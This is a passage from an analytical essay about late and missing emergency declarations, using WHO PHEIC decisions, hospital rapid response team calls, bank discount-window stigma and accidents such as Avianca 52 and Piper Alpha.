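In 2022, Tedros declared mpox an emergency although nine members of the committee opposed it and six supported it. No Director-General had overruled a committee before. In 2026, he declared the Ebola emergency in the DRC and Uganda before convening a committee, which he told reporters three days later was also a first (WHO, 2026). The committee met on 19 May and agreed.

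The regulations allow the official to declare an emergency without first putting the question to a committee if the affected states agree that there is one, and both governments did. This option had been available since the first declaration in 2009. A state that objects can still force the question to a committee, so the quickest procedure is unavailable when a government is trying to play down an outbreak.

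WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) gives the reasons for the 2026 declaration. The DRC had only eight laboratory-confirmed cases, alongside 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. But eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, and two people with no apparent link to each other had fallen ill in Kampala after travelling from the DRC. Both facts suggested that the outbreak was much larger than the recorded count. Missing data was therefore a reason to declare an emergency in May 2026, although it had been a reason to wait in January 2020. The declaration was precautionary, and the size of the epidemic soon justified it.

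The quick declaration did not contain the disease. By mid-August there were 5,021 confirmed cases and 2,378 deaths, according to Xinhua's *DR Congo Ebola outbreak remains global health emergency as cases surge* (2026), which quotes Tedros saying the epidemic "had a big head start". By 17 November there were more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths, according to WHO (2026). The virus had been circulating undetected for some time before the alert of 5 May, and a common rapid-testing machine, the GeneXpert, cannot detect it, according to the temporary recommendations. The declaration came two days after laboratory confirmation and could hardly have come much sooner, so the time was lost in detection, as at Three Mile Island. A declaration also does not supply more money, better coordination or more work with local communities, all of which *We Are Losing the Fight Against the Bundibugyo Ebola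 Outbreak* (2026), by the Independent Panel, called for in August.

### How committees have applied the definition

Several committees have considered an outbreak and never recommended declaring an emergency. The MERS committee met ten times between 2013 and 2015 about the respiratory disease, which spread from camels to people in the Middle East. South Korea alone had 186 cases and 38 deaths. WHO also convened committees for yellow fever in 2016 and for a smaller Ebola outbreak in the DRC in 2018, but did not declare an emergency for either.

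*An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees* (Mullen, Potter and colleagues, 2020) examines all 66 official statements from committee meetings between 2009 and early 2020 to find out how committees reached such different results. The statements covered nine events, six of which became PHEICs. For each statement, the researchers recorded which of the three conditions the committee relied on, what language it used, and what other factors it mentioned.

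They found that committees often failed to say which conditions an event met, and treated similar facts differently.

| Condition | Treated as supporting a declaration | Treated differently elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Extraordinary event | Gaps in knowledge about H1N1 and Zika | Similar gaps for MERS and COVID-19, which committees never called extraordinary |
| Risk of international spread | The Hajj pilgrimage, for polio | The Hajj, for MERS |
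| Need for a coordinated response | A response that needed international coordination, for Ebola in West Africa | A response that needed international support but was already "rapid and comprehensive", for the smaller DRC outbreak |

The committee for Zika recommended a declaration without mentioning the risk of international spread, although 25 countries in the Americas had reported cases. In June 2019, by contrast, the committee for Ebola in the DRC concluded that the outbreak did not meet all three conditions, although its own statements seemed to show that it did. The committee called the outbreak extraordinary, acknowledged that the Ugandan cases were international spread, and urged other countries to give more money and support.

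A later study, *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?*, extended the analysis to 101 statements and ten events, up to November 2023. One researcher read and coded every statement without a fixed list of categories, and the whole team then agreed on the themes. The study confirmed the inconsistency but also found improvement. Statements averaged 1,020 words before COVID-19 and 2,992 afterwards, and the mpox committee of 2022 was the first to discuss all three conditions in substance and set out its members' disagreements. Committees also gave reasons that are not in the definition. In January 2023, for example, the COVID-19 committee advised keeping the emergency in place partly to maintain the world's attention.

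Both studies rely on published statements, and a committee may have reasoned more carefully in private than its statement shows. The coding also takes some judgement. Mullen and colleagues credit the H1N1 committee with finding the event extraordinary, one of the three conditions, but the later study points out that the committee's statement never explicitly did so. This disagreement lends some support to the complaint that both studies make.

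The word "extraordinary" is so vague that there is no point at which a PHEIC declaration is clearly overdue. NRC inspectors could compare the water level at Oyster Creek with a number in a table, but critics of a late PHEIC have no such number and end up arguing about what the word means.

### Why WHO has held back

WHO's experience in 2009 gave its officials a reason for caution. WHO declared H1N1 a PHEIC within a week of the first US report and, on 11 June, moved to the highest phase of its separate pandemic scale. The virus proved milder than many had feared, and governments had spent heavily on vaccines and drugs that they did not use. In 2010 an investigation in the *British Medical Journal* and an inquiry by the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly criticised WHO over its advisers' ties to drug companies and its refusal to name the committee's members while it was sitting.

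An independent review reported in 2011 that it found no evidence of commercial influence, but it criticised the secrecy. Critics were much angrier about the pandemic phase and the purchases that followed from it than about the PHEIC of April. The case that the PHEIC was premature is weak. A new influenza virus was then spreading between people in two countries, and researchers later estimated that it killed between 150,000 and 575,000 people in its first year. An official deciding on the next emergency would still have remembered the accusations.

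In March 2015 the Associated Press published an investigation of the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, based on internal WHO emails and memos. In early June 2014, two months before WHO declared an emergency, its staff had discussed declaring one. A memo prepared for the Director-General, Margaret Chan, warned that the affected countries might see a declaration as a hostile act and cooperate less. Other messages raised concerns that it could harm those countries' economies and the pilgrimage to Mecca. WHO denied that politics had delayed the decision. Bruce Aylward, who was leading its Ebola response, said a declaration would not have solved the problem by itself, because governments had responded to the actual declaration by restricting travel when they should have sent people and money.

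These messages show what officials worried about, but not how much each worry influenced the decision. The worries fit the Director-General's incentives. WHO needs a government's permission to work in its country, and member states elect the Director-General. The damage to reputation from a declaration falls mainly on the affected country, which can then make WHO's work harder.

#### Travel and trade restrictions

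The fear that declarations lead to border closures has a factual basis. When WHO declared the Ebola emergency in August 2014, it advised against general bans on travel or trade. Rhymer and Speare, writing in WHO's *Bulletin* in 2017, found information on the travel policies of 187 countries during that epidemic. Nearly a third of these countries went beyond WHO's advice. Forty-three barred foreigners who had recently been in a country with widespread Ebola, and 15 more imposed other substantial restrictions, such as requiring quarantine or a medical certificate.

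The proportion was far higher with COVID-19. WHO again advised against restrictions when it declared the emergency. By 27 February 2020, 38 countries had reported to WHO measures that significantly interfered with international traffic, and by late April the UN's tourism agency found restrictions at every destination worldwide. States that go further than WHO recommends are supposed to report their measures and justify them scientifically, but the regulations set no penalty for states that don't.

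WHO's advice has not always been clear or right. *An analysis of WHO's Temporary Recommendations on international travel and trade measures* (Lee, Grépin and colleagues, 2023) reviewed committee statements from 2009 to 2023 and found the recommendations often hard to interpret or to relate to states' legal duties. Some countries that closed their borders early in 2020, such as New Zealand, had very few deaths that year. Governments that ignored WHO's advice therefore did not necessarily act foolishly.

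In 2026 countries reacted almost immediately. On 17 May WHO asked countries not to close their borders or restrict travel and trade, arguing that closures push people towards unmonitored crossings and hamper the response. The next day the United States announced restrictions on visitors from the DRC, Uganda and South Sudan, according to Scientific American's *U.S. bans travel from three African countries as Ebola outbreak spreads* (2026). WHO had not recorded the virus in South Sudan. Canada stopped accepting visitors from the same three countries for 90 days, and Mexico also introduced entry bans, according to Pulse Uganda's *More countries impose travel restrictions on Uganda* (2026). Uganda closed its border with the DRC.

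Reuters' *Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola risk rises* (2026) attributes such travel restrictions to WHO's decision. That is plausible, but news of an outbreak often arrives with news of a declaration, and governments react to both. Senegal closed its border with Guinea in March 2014, more than four months before the PHEIC, and North Korea shut out foreign tourists in January 2020 while the committee was still debating. None of the counts separates countries that acted because of a declaration from those that would have acted anyway. Declaring probably does less harm than the number of bans suggests.

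Bans can also cause delay earlier, by giving governments a reason to hide an outbreak. David Heymann of Chatham House, a British research institute, told the *ESWI pandemic preparedness summit* in 2022 that some countries did not report infections under the original 1969 regulations because they wanted to avoid economic sanctions. Tedros gave a similar warning about the May 2026 bans, according to Anadolu Agency's *World Health Organisation chief warns countries against travel restrictions due to Ebola* (2026).

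### Whether to weigh the consequences of declaring

Committees have sometimes said openly that they considered the effects of a declaration. During the DRC epidemic, one committee reported that it had "extensively debated the impact of a PHEIC declaration on the response". In June 2019, its acting chair told reporters that the members saw nothing to gain from declaring and potentially a lot to lose.

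Mullen and colleagues object that this is not the committee's job. None of the definition's three conditions concerns trade or politics, and the members are mostly specialists in disease, with no particular ability to predict how finance ministries or airlines will behave. They recommend that committees assess only the technical evidence on each condition, and that WHO deal with unjustified travel bans separately. Opinio Juris makes a similar argument on legal grounds, saying that Article 48 of the regulations asks the committee for its views on whether an event is a PHEIC and leaves it no room to consider anything beyond the legal criteria.

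The case for weighing consequences is that a declaration is an action as well as a finding. It can lead countries to close their borders, which can keep out the doctors, laboratory supplies and food that an affected region needs. If a declaration would cut these off and bring no extra help, declaring because an event fits a definition could lead to deaths. In the terms of the cost test, the June 2019 committee thought that L was close to zero, because the response was already under way, and that C was large.

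This reasoning is sound, but the committee seems to have underestimated L. In the same statement, it appealed for more international money and support, which suggests that the world was not paying enough attention and that an alarm might have helped. A month later, attracting attention was one of the reasons for declaring an emergency.

The regulations also treat likely border closures differently from the way the committee did. A significant risk of travel or trade restrictions is one of the four reasons for a state to notify WHO, so it counts in favour of involving the organisation. The drafters wanted WHO to give measured advice early, before frightened governments improvised their own measures. The Director-General must also consider the risk of interference with international traffic, and the 2026 declaration records that Tedros did so. The regulations therefore give the Director-General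 some basis for considering border closures, but give the committee much less.

David Fidler, a specialist in international health law, argued in an article on the 2019 controversy that the damage went beyond the outbreak itself. Many experts believed that the epidemic plainly met the definition of an emergency well before July. By declining three times to declare one, for reasons outside the definition, the committee and the Director-General had, in his view, weakened confidence in the regulations and in WHO's willingness to follow them. In *WHO Declarations of Public Health Emergencies Need to Better Use Expert Advice*, Pielke quotes Fidler on the "radical nature" of the power to declare. It is radical because governments agreed to let an international official announce an emergency on their territory even if they objected. They have less reason to accept this if they cannot predict when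 the official will use the power.

Fidler's point is about later emergencies, which a committee weighing one outbreak will tend to leave out. Not declaring might save a region some trade losses this year. But if other governments learn from it that an outbreak can be out of control without a WHO declaration, they will judge the next one for themselves, and some will close their borders early to be safe. Nobody has measured this effect, and the refusals to declare in 2019 may have done less harm to WHO's standing than COVID-19 did a few months later.

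The two positions are easier to reconcile if assessing an event and declaring an emergency are separate jobs. A committee could state in writing whether an event meets each condition and give its evidence. If the Director-General then held back because of likely border closures, the public could see that decision and who made it. The drawback is that the published finding would itself alarm governments, and some would close their borders in response. But under current practice, a committee worried about trade can find that an outbreak is not extraordinary, and outsiders cannot tell that trade was the reason.

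### An all-or-nothing alarm

Until 2025 a PHEIC was the only level in the regulations, whereas systems such as the one for classifying famine have five phases. Tedros complained about this in January 2020 and suggested an intermediate level. The COVID-19 committee, which had just split over whether to declare a PHEIC, criticised the "restrictive and binary nature" of the choice.

A hypothetical example shows why having only one alarm level encourages silence. Suppose an epidemic would cause a loss of 1,000 units that a full alarm would prevent, but the alarm itself would cause a loss of 200 units, mostly through closed borders. Declaring is worthwhile only if the epidemic is more than 20% likely. An intermediate alert that sends laboratory teams and money without frightening airlines might cause a loss of only 20 units and prevent 400 of the 1,000, so it would be worthwhile above 5%.

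| Probability of the epidemic | Expected gain from full alarm | Expected gain from intermediate alert | Best choice with one level | Best choice with two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −100 | 20 | Silence | Intermediate alert |
| 25% | 50 | 80 | Full alarm | Intermediate alert |
| 40% | 200 | 140 | Full alarm | Full alarm |

When the probability is 10%, an official with only one alert level is right not to use it, and the region gets no help. An intermediate alert would get help to the region in that case. It would also make full alarms less frequent, since it is the better choice up to 30%. On these numbers the extra level is an improvement, but a nervous official could use it to avoid the full alarm at 40%, much as the forecaster worried about embarrassment chose amber over red. The whole benefit depends on governments staying calm at the intermediate level. If they closed their borders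 at any announcement from Geneva, the intermediate alert would do as much harm as the full one and achieve less.

In January 2022 the United States proposed an amendment that would have let the Director-General issue an intermediate alert for events that fell short of a PHEIC. Later drafts contained a similar idea, and negotiators dropped it. The amendments that WHO's member states adopted on 1 June 2024 added a level above the PHEIC, called a pandemic emergency. It is a PHEIC caused by a communicable disease that also meets four conditions:

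- It has spread widely to and within several states, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It exceeds the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid, equitable and stronger international action involving the whole of government and society.

The new level took effect on 19 September 2025, except in states that had rejected the amendments in time. The earlier version of the regulations still applies to those states. The United States rejected the amendments on 18 July, according to New India Abroad's *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules* (2025), and Italy did so in the same week.

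A level above the PHEIC helps somewhat with communication, since "pandemic emergency" means more to most people than "PHEIC". It might also make a PHEIC easier to declare, now that it is no longer WHO's highest alert but only the level for a regional crisis, such as the one described in Health Policy Watch's *Ebola outbreak is a deadly regional threat*.

The speed of the 2026 declaration is consistent with that, but a single case isn't enough to separate the effect of the new level from the effect of having a Director-General who had already overruled one committee.

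Even after the amendments, an outbreak that falls just short of a PHEIC gets no formal alert. The amendments also left the three original conditions vague and set no deadline for a decision. *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?* warns that the new conditions overlap with the old ones, since both levels involve international spread, and that committees could apply the two definitions inconsistently.

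The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention, the African Union's health agency, can now declare a continental emergency. *From PHEIC to PHECs* describes this power as a pivotal change for a continent that has long relied on WHO to declare emergencies. The agency first used it for mpox on 13 August 2024, one day before WHO declared a PHEIC. If one agency hesitates, the other can still act, but governments may also receive conflicting judgments about the same outbreak.

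The Director-General also decides when to end a PHEIC, after advice from the committee. WHO's *3rd #meeting of #IHR(2005) #Emergency #Committee regarding the upsurge of #mpox 2024* (2025) reports that Tedros kept the 2024 mpox emergency in place in February 2025, on the committee's unanimous advice. He ended it in September 2025. The recommendations expire after three months, which forces a regular review, but the polio emergency has been renewed through such reviews for a very long time.

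The Ebola epidemic of 2026 was the first test of the higher level. On 18 August the committee advised that the epidemic was still a PHEIC but not a pandemic emergency, and Tedros agreed, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). Uganda had detected no new cases since 16 July, so the disease was concentrated in one country and wide spread across several states was hard to establish. The epidemic stayed at the same level from May to August, while confirmed cases rose from ten to more than 5,000.

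## Measuring late and missing declarations, and their causes

Most late declarations are discovered because a disaster followed. Investigators reconstructed the hours before the declaration at Three Mile Island because the core melted, and critics counted the 138 days before the West African Ebola declaration because thousands of people died. Nobody does this when a crew declares promptly, or when it fails to declare and no serious harm follows. Because the well-known failures were selected by outcome, they can show how declarations go wrong but can't be used to estimate how often they do.

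### Four ways to count

Suppose an agency has a complete record of 200 cases that met its criteria for an emergency. Staff declared 120 of them on time, declared 50 late and never declared the other 30, so they were on time in 60% of cases. An auditor who works from the file of declarations sees only 170 cases and reports that 71% were on time. If disaster followed in two of the on-time cases, five of the late ones and six of the undeclared ones, an inquiry into the disasters would find that staff had declared on time in only two cases out of 13.

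| Where the count starts | On time | Late | Never | Share on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All qualifying cases | 120 | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| Declarations | 120 | 50 | not seen | 71% |
| Disasters | 2 | 5 | 6 | 15% |

The auditor's method also rewards staff for never declaring an emergency rather than declaring it late. If staff declared none of the 50 late cases, the audit score would be perfect, but the true figure would still be 60%.

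The most direct measure of lateness is the time between a case meeting the criterion and the declaration. The start time should preferably come from an instrument or log that the declarer does not control. An average of these times leaves out the 30 of the 200 cases that were never declared, so it is better to report the share of all 200 that were declared within the limit.

A second measure is the share of qualifying cases that nobody declared. Calculating it requires a list of qualifying cases that doesn't depend on anyone having raised the alarm. Criteria as vague as WHO's make such a list nearly impossible to compile.

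Where criteria call for judgement, outsiders can re-rate past cases by choosing a tier from the evidence available at the time, without knowing what the declarer chose or how the case ended. Reviewers aren't told the ending because people who know it tend to think the signs were clearer than they were. Re-rating finds declarations that were too high or too low, but only among the cases reviewers receive. In *Mature rapid response system and potentially avoidable cardiopulmonary arrests in hospital*, Galhotra, DeVita and colleagues reviewed a year of cardiac arrests at a Pittsburgh hospital, 111 in all, for avoidable causes. That method can find a missed warning before an arrest, but not one in a patient who recovered without having an arrest. Drill scores at nuclear plants are also re-ratings, but of cases the evaluator wrote.

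The last measure is how much extra people pay to get help without being seen to ask for it. It can reveal reluctance even where no emergency has gone undeclared, but it works only in a market that offers the same help in two ways, one more visible than the other.

### Rapid response teams

Hospital wards suit the first two measures because nurses record patients' pulse, breathing and blood pressure whether or not anyone raises an alarm. Researchers can use the charts to count the patients who met the criteria for an emergency call but did not get one.

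Many hospitals have a rapid response team, also called a medical emergency team, of intensive-care staff who come to any ward where a patient is getting worse. The nurse or junior doctor at the bedside is usually both assessor and declarer. The best-known trial of these teams, MERIT, used typical criteria, any one of which justified a call:

- Something threatens the patient's airway.
- Breathing stops, or its rate falls below 5 or rises above 36 breaths a minute.
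- The heart stops, the pulse falls below 40 or rises above 140, or systolic blood pressure (the upper figure) falls below 90.
- The patient has repeated or prolonged seizures, or drops more than two points on the Glasgow coma scale, a 15-point measure of consciousness.
- Staff are seriously worried about a patient who meets none of the other criteria.

A healthy adult at rest breathes roughly 12 to 20 times a minute, so someone whose breathing rate meets these criteria is in serious trouble. The last criterion serves the same purpose as the nuclear rule that lets an emergency director declare an emergency based on judgement.

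*Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (2005) reports the MERIT trial, which randomly assigned 12 Australian hospitals to introduce an emergency team and 11 to carry on as before. After four months of training, researchers counted events for six months. Hospitals with the new system called an emergency team nearly three times as often as the others (8.7 against 3.1 calls per 1,000 admissions). But cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care occurred at a combined rate of 5.31 per 1,000 admissions with the system and 5.86 without it. If the teams had no effect, a difference at least that large would still occur by chance about 64% of the time.

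The trial was a weak test of whether prompt calls save lives, because staff so often made no call. Among patients who met the criteria and then went to intensive care, only 30% had a call first, compared with about 9% in the control hospitals. If a timely call prevented one in five of the bad events, raising the share of patients who get a call from 9% to 30% would prevent only about 4% of those events, far too few for a trial of this size to detect. Piquette and Fowler made the same point about missing calls in *Do medical emergency teams improve the outcomes*, a commentary published that year.

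*Six year audit of cardiac arrests and medical emergency team calls* lists the investigators' other explanations. The teams may not have worked, or cardiac arrest teams in the control hospitals may often have been doing the same job under a different name. Arrests and unexpected deaths fell during the trial across the two groups combined.

That general improvement is a reason to distrust studies that compare a hospital before and after it introduces a team. *Medical Emergency Systems/ Rapid Response Teams for adult in-hospital patients* (Allan, Yeung and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the evidence on these teams for an international resuscitation committee. It found that 39 of 56 non-randomised studies reported significantly fewer cardiac arrests with a team, but none of the three randomised trials did. Hospitals that were improving anyway would produce this pattern. The committee still suggests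 that hospitals consider having a team, but calls its recommendation weak.

*The relationship between early emergency team calls and serious adverse events*, a later analysis of MERIT data on 741,744 patients, reports that serious events were rarer where a larger share of calls came "early", meaning that they did not involve a cardiac arrest or death. This link is less encouraging than it looks because it is partly arithmetic. If two hospitals each make ten early calls, and one has ten arrests and the other five, their early shares are 50% and 67%. The second hospital looks quicker to call only because it had fewer arrests.

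### How often the call comes late or never

Shearer and colleagues (2012) came closest to a full count. They checked 570 inpatients in Melbourne at a single point in time, regardless of what later happened to them, and found 23 who were unstable. Staff had failed to make the proper call for ten of the 23 (43%), according to *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems* (Difonzo, 2019), a review of 31 studies. The afferent limb is the half of the system that notices a problem and calls for help. With so few patients, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter to nearly two-thirds.

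Studies that start from the calls tend to find fewer failures. Difonzo also describes a 2014 study by Boniatti and colleagues of 1,148 patients for whom staff called a team, in which 21.4% of the calls were late. *Failure to activate the in-hospital emergency team* (Barbosa, Gomes and colleagues, 2016) examined 285 calls at a Portuguese hospital and found a failure to call properly in 22.1%. *The critical role of timely medical emergency team activation* (Bachmann, Michimura and colleagues, 2025) found that half of 3,214 patients at the university hospital in Bern had already met a criterion in the 24 hours before the call. That figure is higher, but it uses a broad definition of lateness, which includes patients with a single bad reading that soon passed.

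Studies that start from the worst outcomes find the most lapses. *Barriers and facilitating factors related to use of early warning score* reports an analysis of 144 serious adverse events, such as cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths, at one hospital. Staff had fully followed the protocol for monitoring patients and getting help in only 12 of these events.

| Study | Where the count starts | Size | Late, missing or faulty |
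|---|---|---|---|
| Boniatti and colleagues | Patients with a call | 1,148 | 21% |
| Barbosa and colleagues | Calls | 285 | 22% |
| Bachmann and colleagues | Patients with a call | 3,214 | 50% |
| Shearer and colleagues | All inpatients | 23 who qualified | 43% |
| MERIT, hospitals with a team | Qualifying patients who reached intensive care | not given | 70% |
| *Barriers and facilitating factors* | Serious adverse events | 144 | 92% |

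An average of these figures would be misleading because the hospitals and definitions differ. Apart from Bern, the figures are in the same order as in the 200 invented cases. The count that began with all inpatients is the fairest and by far the smallest. The present evidence suggests that ward staff miss or delay a substantial share of the calls their own rules require, but it doesn't support a precise number.

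### Whether the delay kills

Patients whose call comes late die more often. In Boniatti and colleagues' study, 61.8% of patients with a late call died within 30 days, compared with 41.9% of those with a timely call. In the Portuguese study, more patients died in the group with faulty calls, but the difference was not statistically significant. In Bern, where 23% of all patients died within 30 days, each hour between the first abnormal reading and the call was associated with 3% higher odds of death. If that increase held for every hour, a 20% risk of death would rise to about 26% with a 12-hour delay.

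Sicker patients may be the ones who get late calls, so findings like these don't "imply that the rapid response system is a lifesaving intervention", although *The Impact of Delayed Rapid Response System Activation* (2025), a textbook chapter, argues that they do. Suppose delay did no harm, and 60% of very sick patients died, compared with 20% of the rest. If 70% of the late group and 30% of the prompt group were very sick, 48% of the late group would die, compared with 32% of the prompt group. That 16-point gap is not much smaller than the one Boniatti and colleagues found, although theirs remained after some statistical adjustment.

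The Bern study shows how hard this adjustment is. Bachmann and colleagues adjusted for age, cancer treatment and whether the patient was admitted for surgery, but they had a measure of how ill patients were only for those who went to intensive care. They also measured delay from the first abnormal reading, and nurses take more readings when they are worried. Cancer patients had a median of 24 sets of readings before the call, against 18 for others, and were more likely to have an abnormal one. Some of that difference must reflect real illness, but closer monitoring alone would make the measured delay start earlier for the patients most likely to die.

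The study also left out anyone who met a criterion and recovered without a call, which makes delay look deadlier than it is. There is also an opposite bias, because staff call at once for patients who suddenly collapse, and many of those patients die, so prompt calls can look less useful than they are. The medical case for treating failing patients quickly is strong in conditions such as sepsis, and some of the association between delay and death is probably causal. Nobody knows how much, but the counts of late and missing calls do not depend on it.

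### Why ward staff do not call

*Diurnal variation in the performance of rapid response systems*, a 2016 review, distinguishes three reasons a call can fail: nobody takes the readings, nobody records them, or nobody acts on them. Only the third is a failure to declare.

In Melbourne, about 70% of the staff looking after patients who had not received a proper response knew that the patient met the criteria, and about three-quarters were "quite" or "very" concerned. More training in reading the chart would not have helped those who already knew. Shearer and colleagues then interviewed 91 staff and traced the failures mainly to the ward's unwritten rules about how people ought to behave.

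Other studies add more practical reasons. *Why do healthcare professionals fail to escalate*, a 2021 synthesis of interview studies, lists staff shortages, poor handovers and a belief that the team was already overworked. Some staff had received no training since their hospital set up its team. One staff member had seen colleagues hold back from calling it "because the patient is not sick enough", even though the team is meant to come early.

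Interviews are limited as evidence because people choose explanations they are comfortable with. It is easier to say "we were short of staff" than "I was afraid of the consultant". Allan and colleagues still list the main reasons the teams are underused as a gap in knowledge.

### What banks pay to avoid asking for help

Banking offers evidence that doesn't rely on self-reports. The US central bank, the Federal Reserve, lends to sound banks that are short of cash through its discount window. A bank that borrows there is in effect declaring its own small emergency. The Federal Reserve keeps the borrower's name secret at the time, but names get out. In August 2007, the *Financial Times* reported Deutsche Bank's borrowing within a business day of the loan. Depositors and lenders may take such news as a sign of weakness, and banks' fear of this is called stigma.

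In December 2007 the Federal Reserve created a second way for banks to borrow from it, the Term Auction Facility, partly to avoid this problem. The same banks could borrow against the same collateral, but each bid for the money alongside other banks and received it three days later, so a bidder did not look desperate. The lowest successful bid set the interest rate for every winner.

*Discount Window Stigma during the 2007-2008 Financial Crisis* (Armantier, Ghysels and colleagues, 2011) uses this to test for stigma. A bank with no fear of stigma should never bid more than the window's rate. If it bids less and wins, it pays less than it would at the window. If it loses, it can still borrow from the window on the day the auction money arrives, so bidding more would only risk paying more than the window's rate.

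Yet 56% of the 1,540 bids in 21 auctions were above the window's rate. Occasional mistakes can't explain this, since half of the banks that ever bid above the rate did so in at least two-thirds of the auctions they entered. The banks also couldn't have been counting on the auctions to settle at a low rate, because from March 2008 most settled above the window's rate.

On average these bids were 44 basis points, or 0.44 percentage points a year, above the window's rate. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, the average jumped to 143 basis points. The fear therefore grew when the banking system most needed banks to ask for help. On a 28-day loan of $100 million, the two premiums come to about $34,000 and $111,000. These are minimum estimates of the stigma, since a bank might have been willing to pay more.

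#### The challenge to the stigma estimates

Hal Scott, a specialist in financial regulation, disputes how much this matters. In *Stigma and the Discount Window* (2026), he points out that the study of 2007–08 measures only extra interest and does not test whether avoiding the window caused any bank to fail or made the crisis worse. He is right. Like the hospital studies, it provides good evidence of reluctance but poor evidence of harm.

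Scott also argues that comparisons between the window and other sources of money are not like for like. This objection is weak for the auction, where the collateral was identical and the remaining differences, such as the right to repay early, mostly favoured the window. It is stronger against newer work.

Armantier, Cipriani and Sarkar (2024), in *Discount Window Stigma After the Global Financial Crisis*, used records of individual overnight loans from 2014 to 2024. They looked for banks that borrowed in the federal funds market, where banks lend to each other, at more than the discount window rate. They found little sign of this before mid-2022, apart from short bursts in 2019 and 2020. It became persistent in mid-2022, eight months before the run on Silicon Valley Bank. In the year or so after the 2023 failures, small US banks borrowed 48.6% of their federal funds at rates above the discount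 window's, paying an average of 13 basis points more on those loans.

Federal funds loans need no collateral and discount window loans do, so a bank might pay extra to avoid pledging its assets. Scott adds that the small banks are a narrow group, since the share for all banks was only 1.6%. Armantier, Cipriani and Sarkar answer the first point by checking what collateral the banks had already pledged. During the turmoil of spring 2023, banks that overpaid could have borrowed 76% of the money from the window against that collateral.

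Their estimate that the small banks paid nearly $500 million in extra interest in about a year is hard to accept. The banks borrowed $1.3 billion a day, and a premium of 13 basis points a year on that amount is about $1.7 million. The estimate appears to count a full year's premium for every night. The premium itself is still a sound measure of reluctance.

The events of March 2023 support both sides. Silicon Valley Bank tried to borrow from the discount window before it failed, but could not get its collateral in place in time. Lending at the window rose from $4.6 billion to $152 billion in six days, which Scott takes as a sign that banks quickly get over any stigma when their survival is at stake. However, First Republic alone borrowed as much as $109 billion overnight around then, and the number of banks with a window loan on an average day rose only from about 49 to 63.

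Of 22 banks that suffered runs that month, nine had borrowed elsewhere at more than the window's rate in the previous 90 days, and only one had borrowed from the window. So desperate banks do ask for help, but several had paid extra to avoid it while they still had time. Their fear of using the window may be misplaced. Between 2014 and 2024, 0.4% of the banks that used it failed, compared with 0.7% of all banks and 2.4% of those that paid more to avoid it.

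### Five causes

Declarers hold back for at least five reasons, which call for different remedies. One way to tell the reasons apart is to ask what single change would get the declarer to act.

| Cause | The declarer would act if |
|---|---|
| Cost | the response used up no money, time or staff |
| Fear of a false alarm | the danger were certain |
| Stigma | no outsider could find out |
| Hierarchy | it did not mean troubling or contradicting someone senior |
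| Doubt about authority | a rule plainly gave them the decision |

Responding to a declaration is itself a burden, and would be even if nobody learned who had declared. A nurse who thinks the emergency team is overstretched is considering this burden, and may be right to do so.

The fear of a false alarm matters only while the declarer might be wrong, so it leads people to wait for one more reading. *We Don't Want to Cry Wolf*, a 2025 study of nurses' experiences of calling rapid response teams, is named after this fear. The Bern figures suggest that nurses worry about false alarms more than they need to. Staff there made 951 calls out of concern, more than for any other reason, and about a third of those patients went on to intensive or intermediate care, compared with 56% for other calls. If staff are expected to call early, a lower share should be acceptable for calls made out of concern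 than for those prompted by a failing pulse.

Declaring an emergency carries a stigma even when the declaration is correct, so better evidence doesn't remove it. The auctions are the clearest example, because banks preferred the route that drew less attention even though the lender and the collateral were the same.

Hierarchy can also lead people to soften a message until it no longer counts as a declaration. On 25 January 1990, Avianca flight 52, from Colombia, circled for more than an hour while waiting to land in New York. The first officer told controllers that the plane needed "priority", and later that it was running out of fuel. The captain had told him to report an emergency, but he never used that word with the controllers, and they did not treat the flight as an emergency. The plane ran out of fuel and crashed on Long Island, killing 73 of the 158 people on board. Deference to the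 controllers is a common explanation, though the crew may have believed that "priority" meant the same thing as "emergency".

Senior staff are not always faster either. In Boniatti and colleagues' study, 29.2% of doctors' calls were late, against 17.6% of nurses' calls. Perhaps the doctors tried to treat the patient themselves first. England's Martha's Rule lets families ask for an urgent review themselves, without relying on a doctor or nurse to call.

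Doubt about who has authority should be the easiest of the five causes to remove, since it takes only a sentence in the rules. *What Evidence is Available on Rapid Response Systems Across Europe?*, a 2025 review of 23 studies, found that ten did not report who was allowed to call the team, and only four described systems in which any staff member could. The hospitals may have had rules on this that the articles left out, but the Norwegian survey of trauma teams found the same gap in hospitals' own rules.

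The Piper Alpha disaster shows how this doubt can delay action when a declaration is also expensive. The North Sea oil platform exploded at about 22:00 on 6 July 1988, and 167 people died. Two neighbouring platforms, Claymore and Tartan, fed oil into the same pipeline system, and their pressure helped to drive oil back towards the fire. Claymore's crew could see the flames, but the platform kept pumping for about an hour while its manager tried to consult the company onshore. The manager had the authority to stop, but a shutdown meant lost production and a slow restart, and nobody had prepared the managers for an emergency on another platform. Stopping sooner would have starved the oil fire, although it could not have quickly emptied the high-pressure gas lines that did the worst damage.

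## Rules that make timely declaration easier, and what they cost

The manager of Claymore had the power to stop pumping but did not feel free to. Rule-writers have tried several ways to help people in that position, and the simplest is to let someone else raise the alarm.

### A second telephone number in English hospitals

Martha Mills injured her pancreas in a fall from her bicycle, developed sepsis in an English hospital, and died in 2021, aged 13. Staff did not respond when her family told them she was getting worse. In 2022 a coroner ruled that she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care earlier.

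Martha's Rule, which the National Health Service (NHS) began to introduce in 2024, is meant to address delays caused by hierarchy. Staff must ask patients at least once a day how they feel and whether they are getting better or worse. Any member of staff can ask a different team to review a patient. Patients and their families can call for the same review at any hour, on a number the hospital advertises. The caller only brings in an assessor from outside the ward and doesn't declare an emergency. A false alarm therefore leads to little more than a bedside visit, which is why the NHS can give the number to everyone.

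Hospitals received 13,481 calls between September 2024 and March 2026, according to NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026).

| Caller | Calls | Share about a patient who was getting acutely worse |
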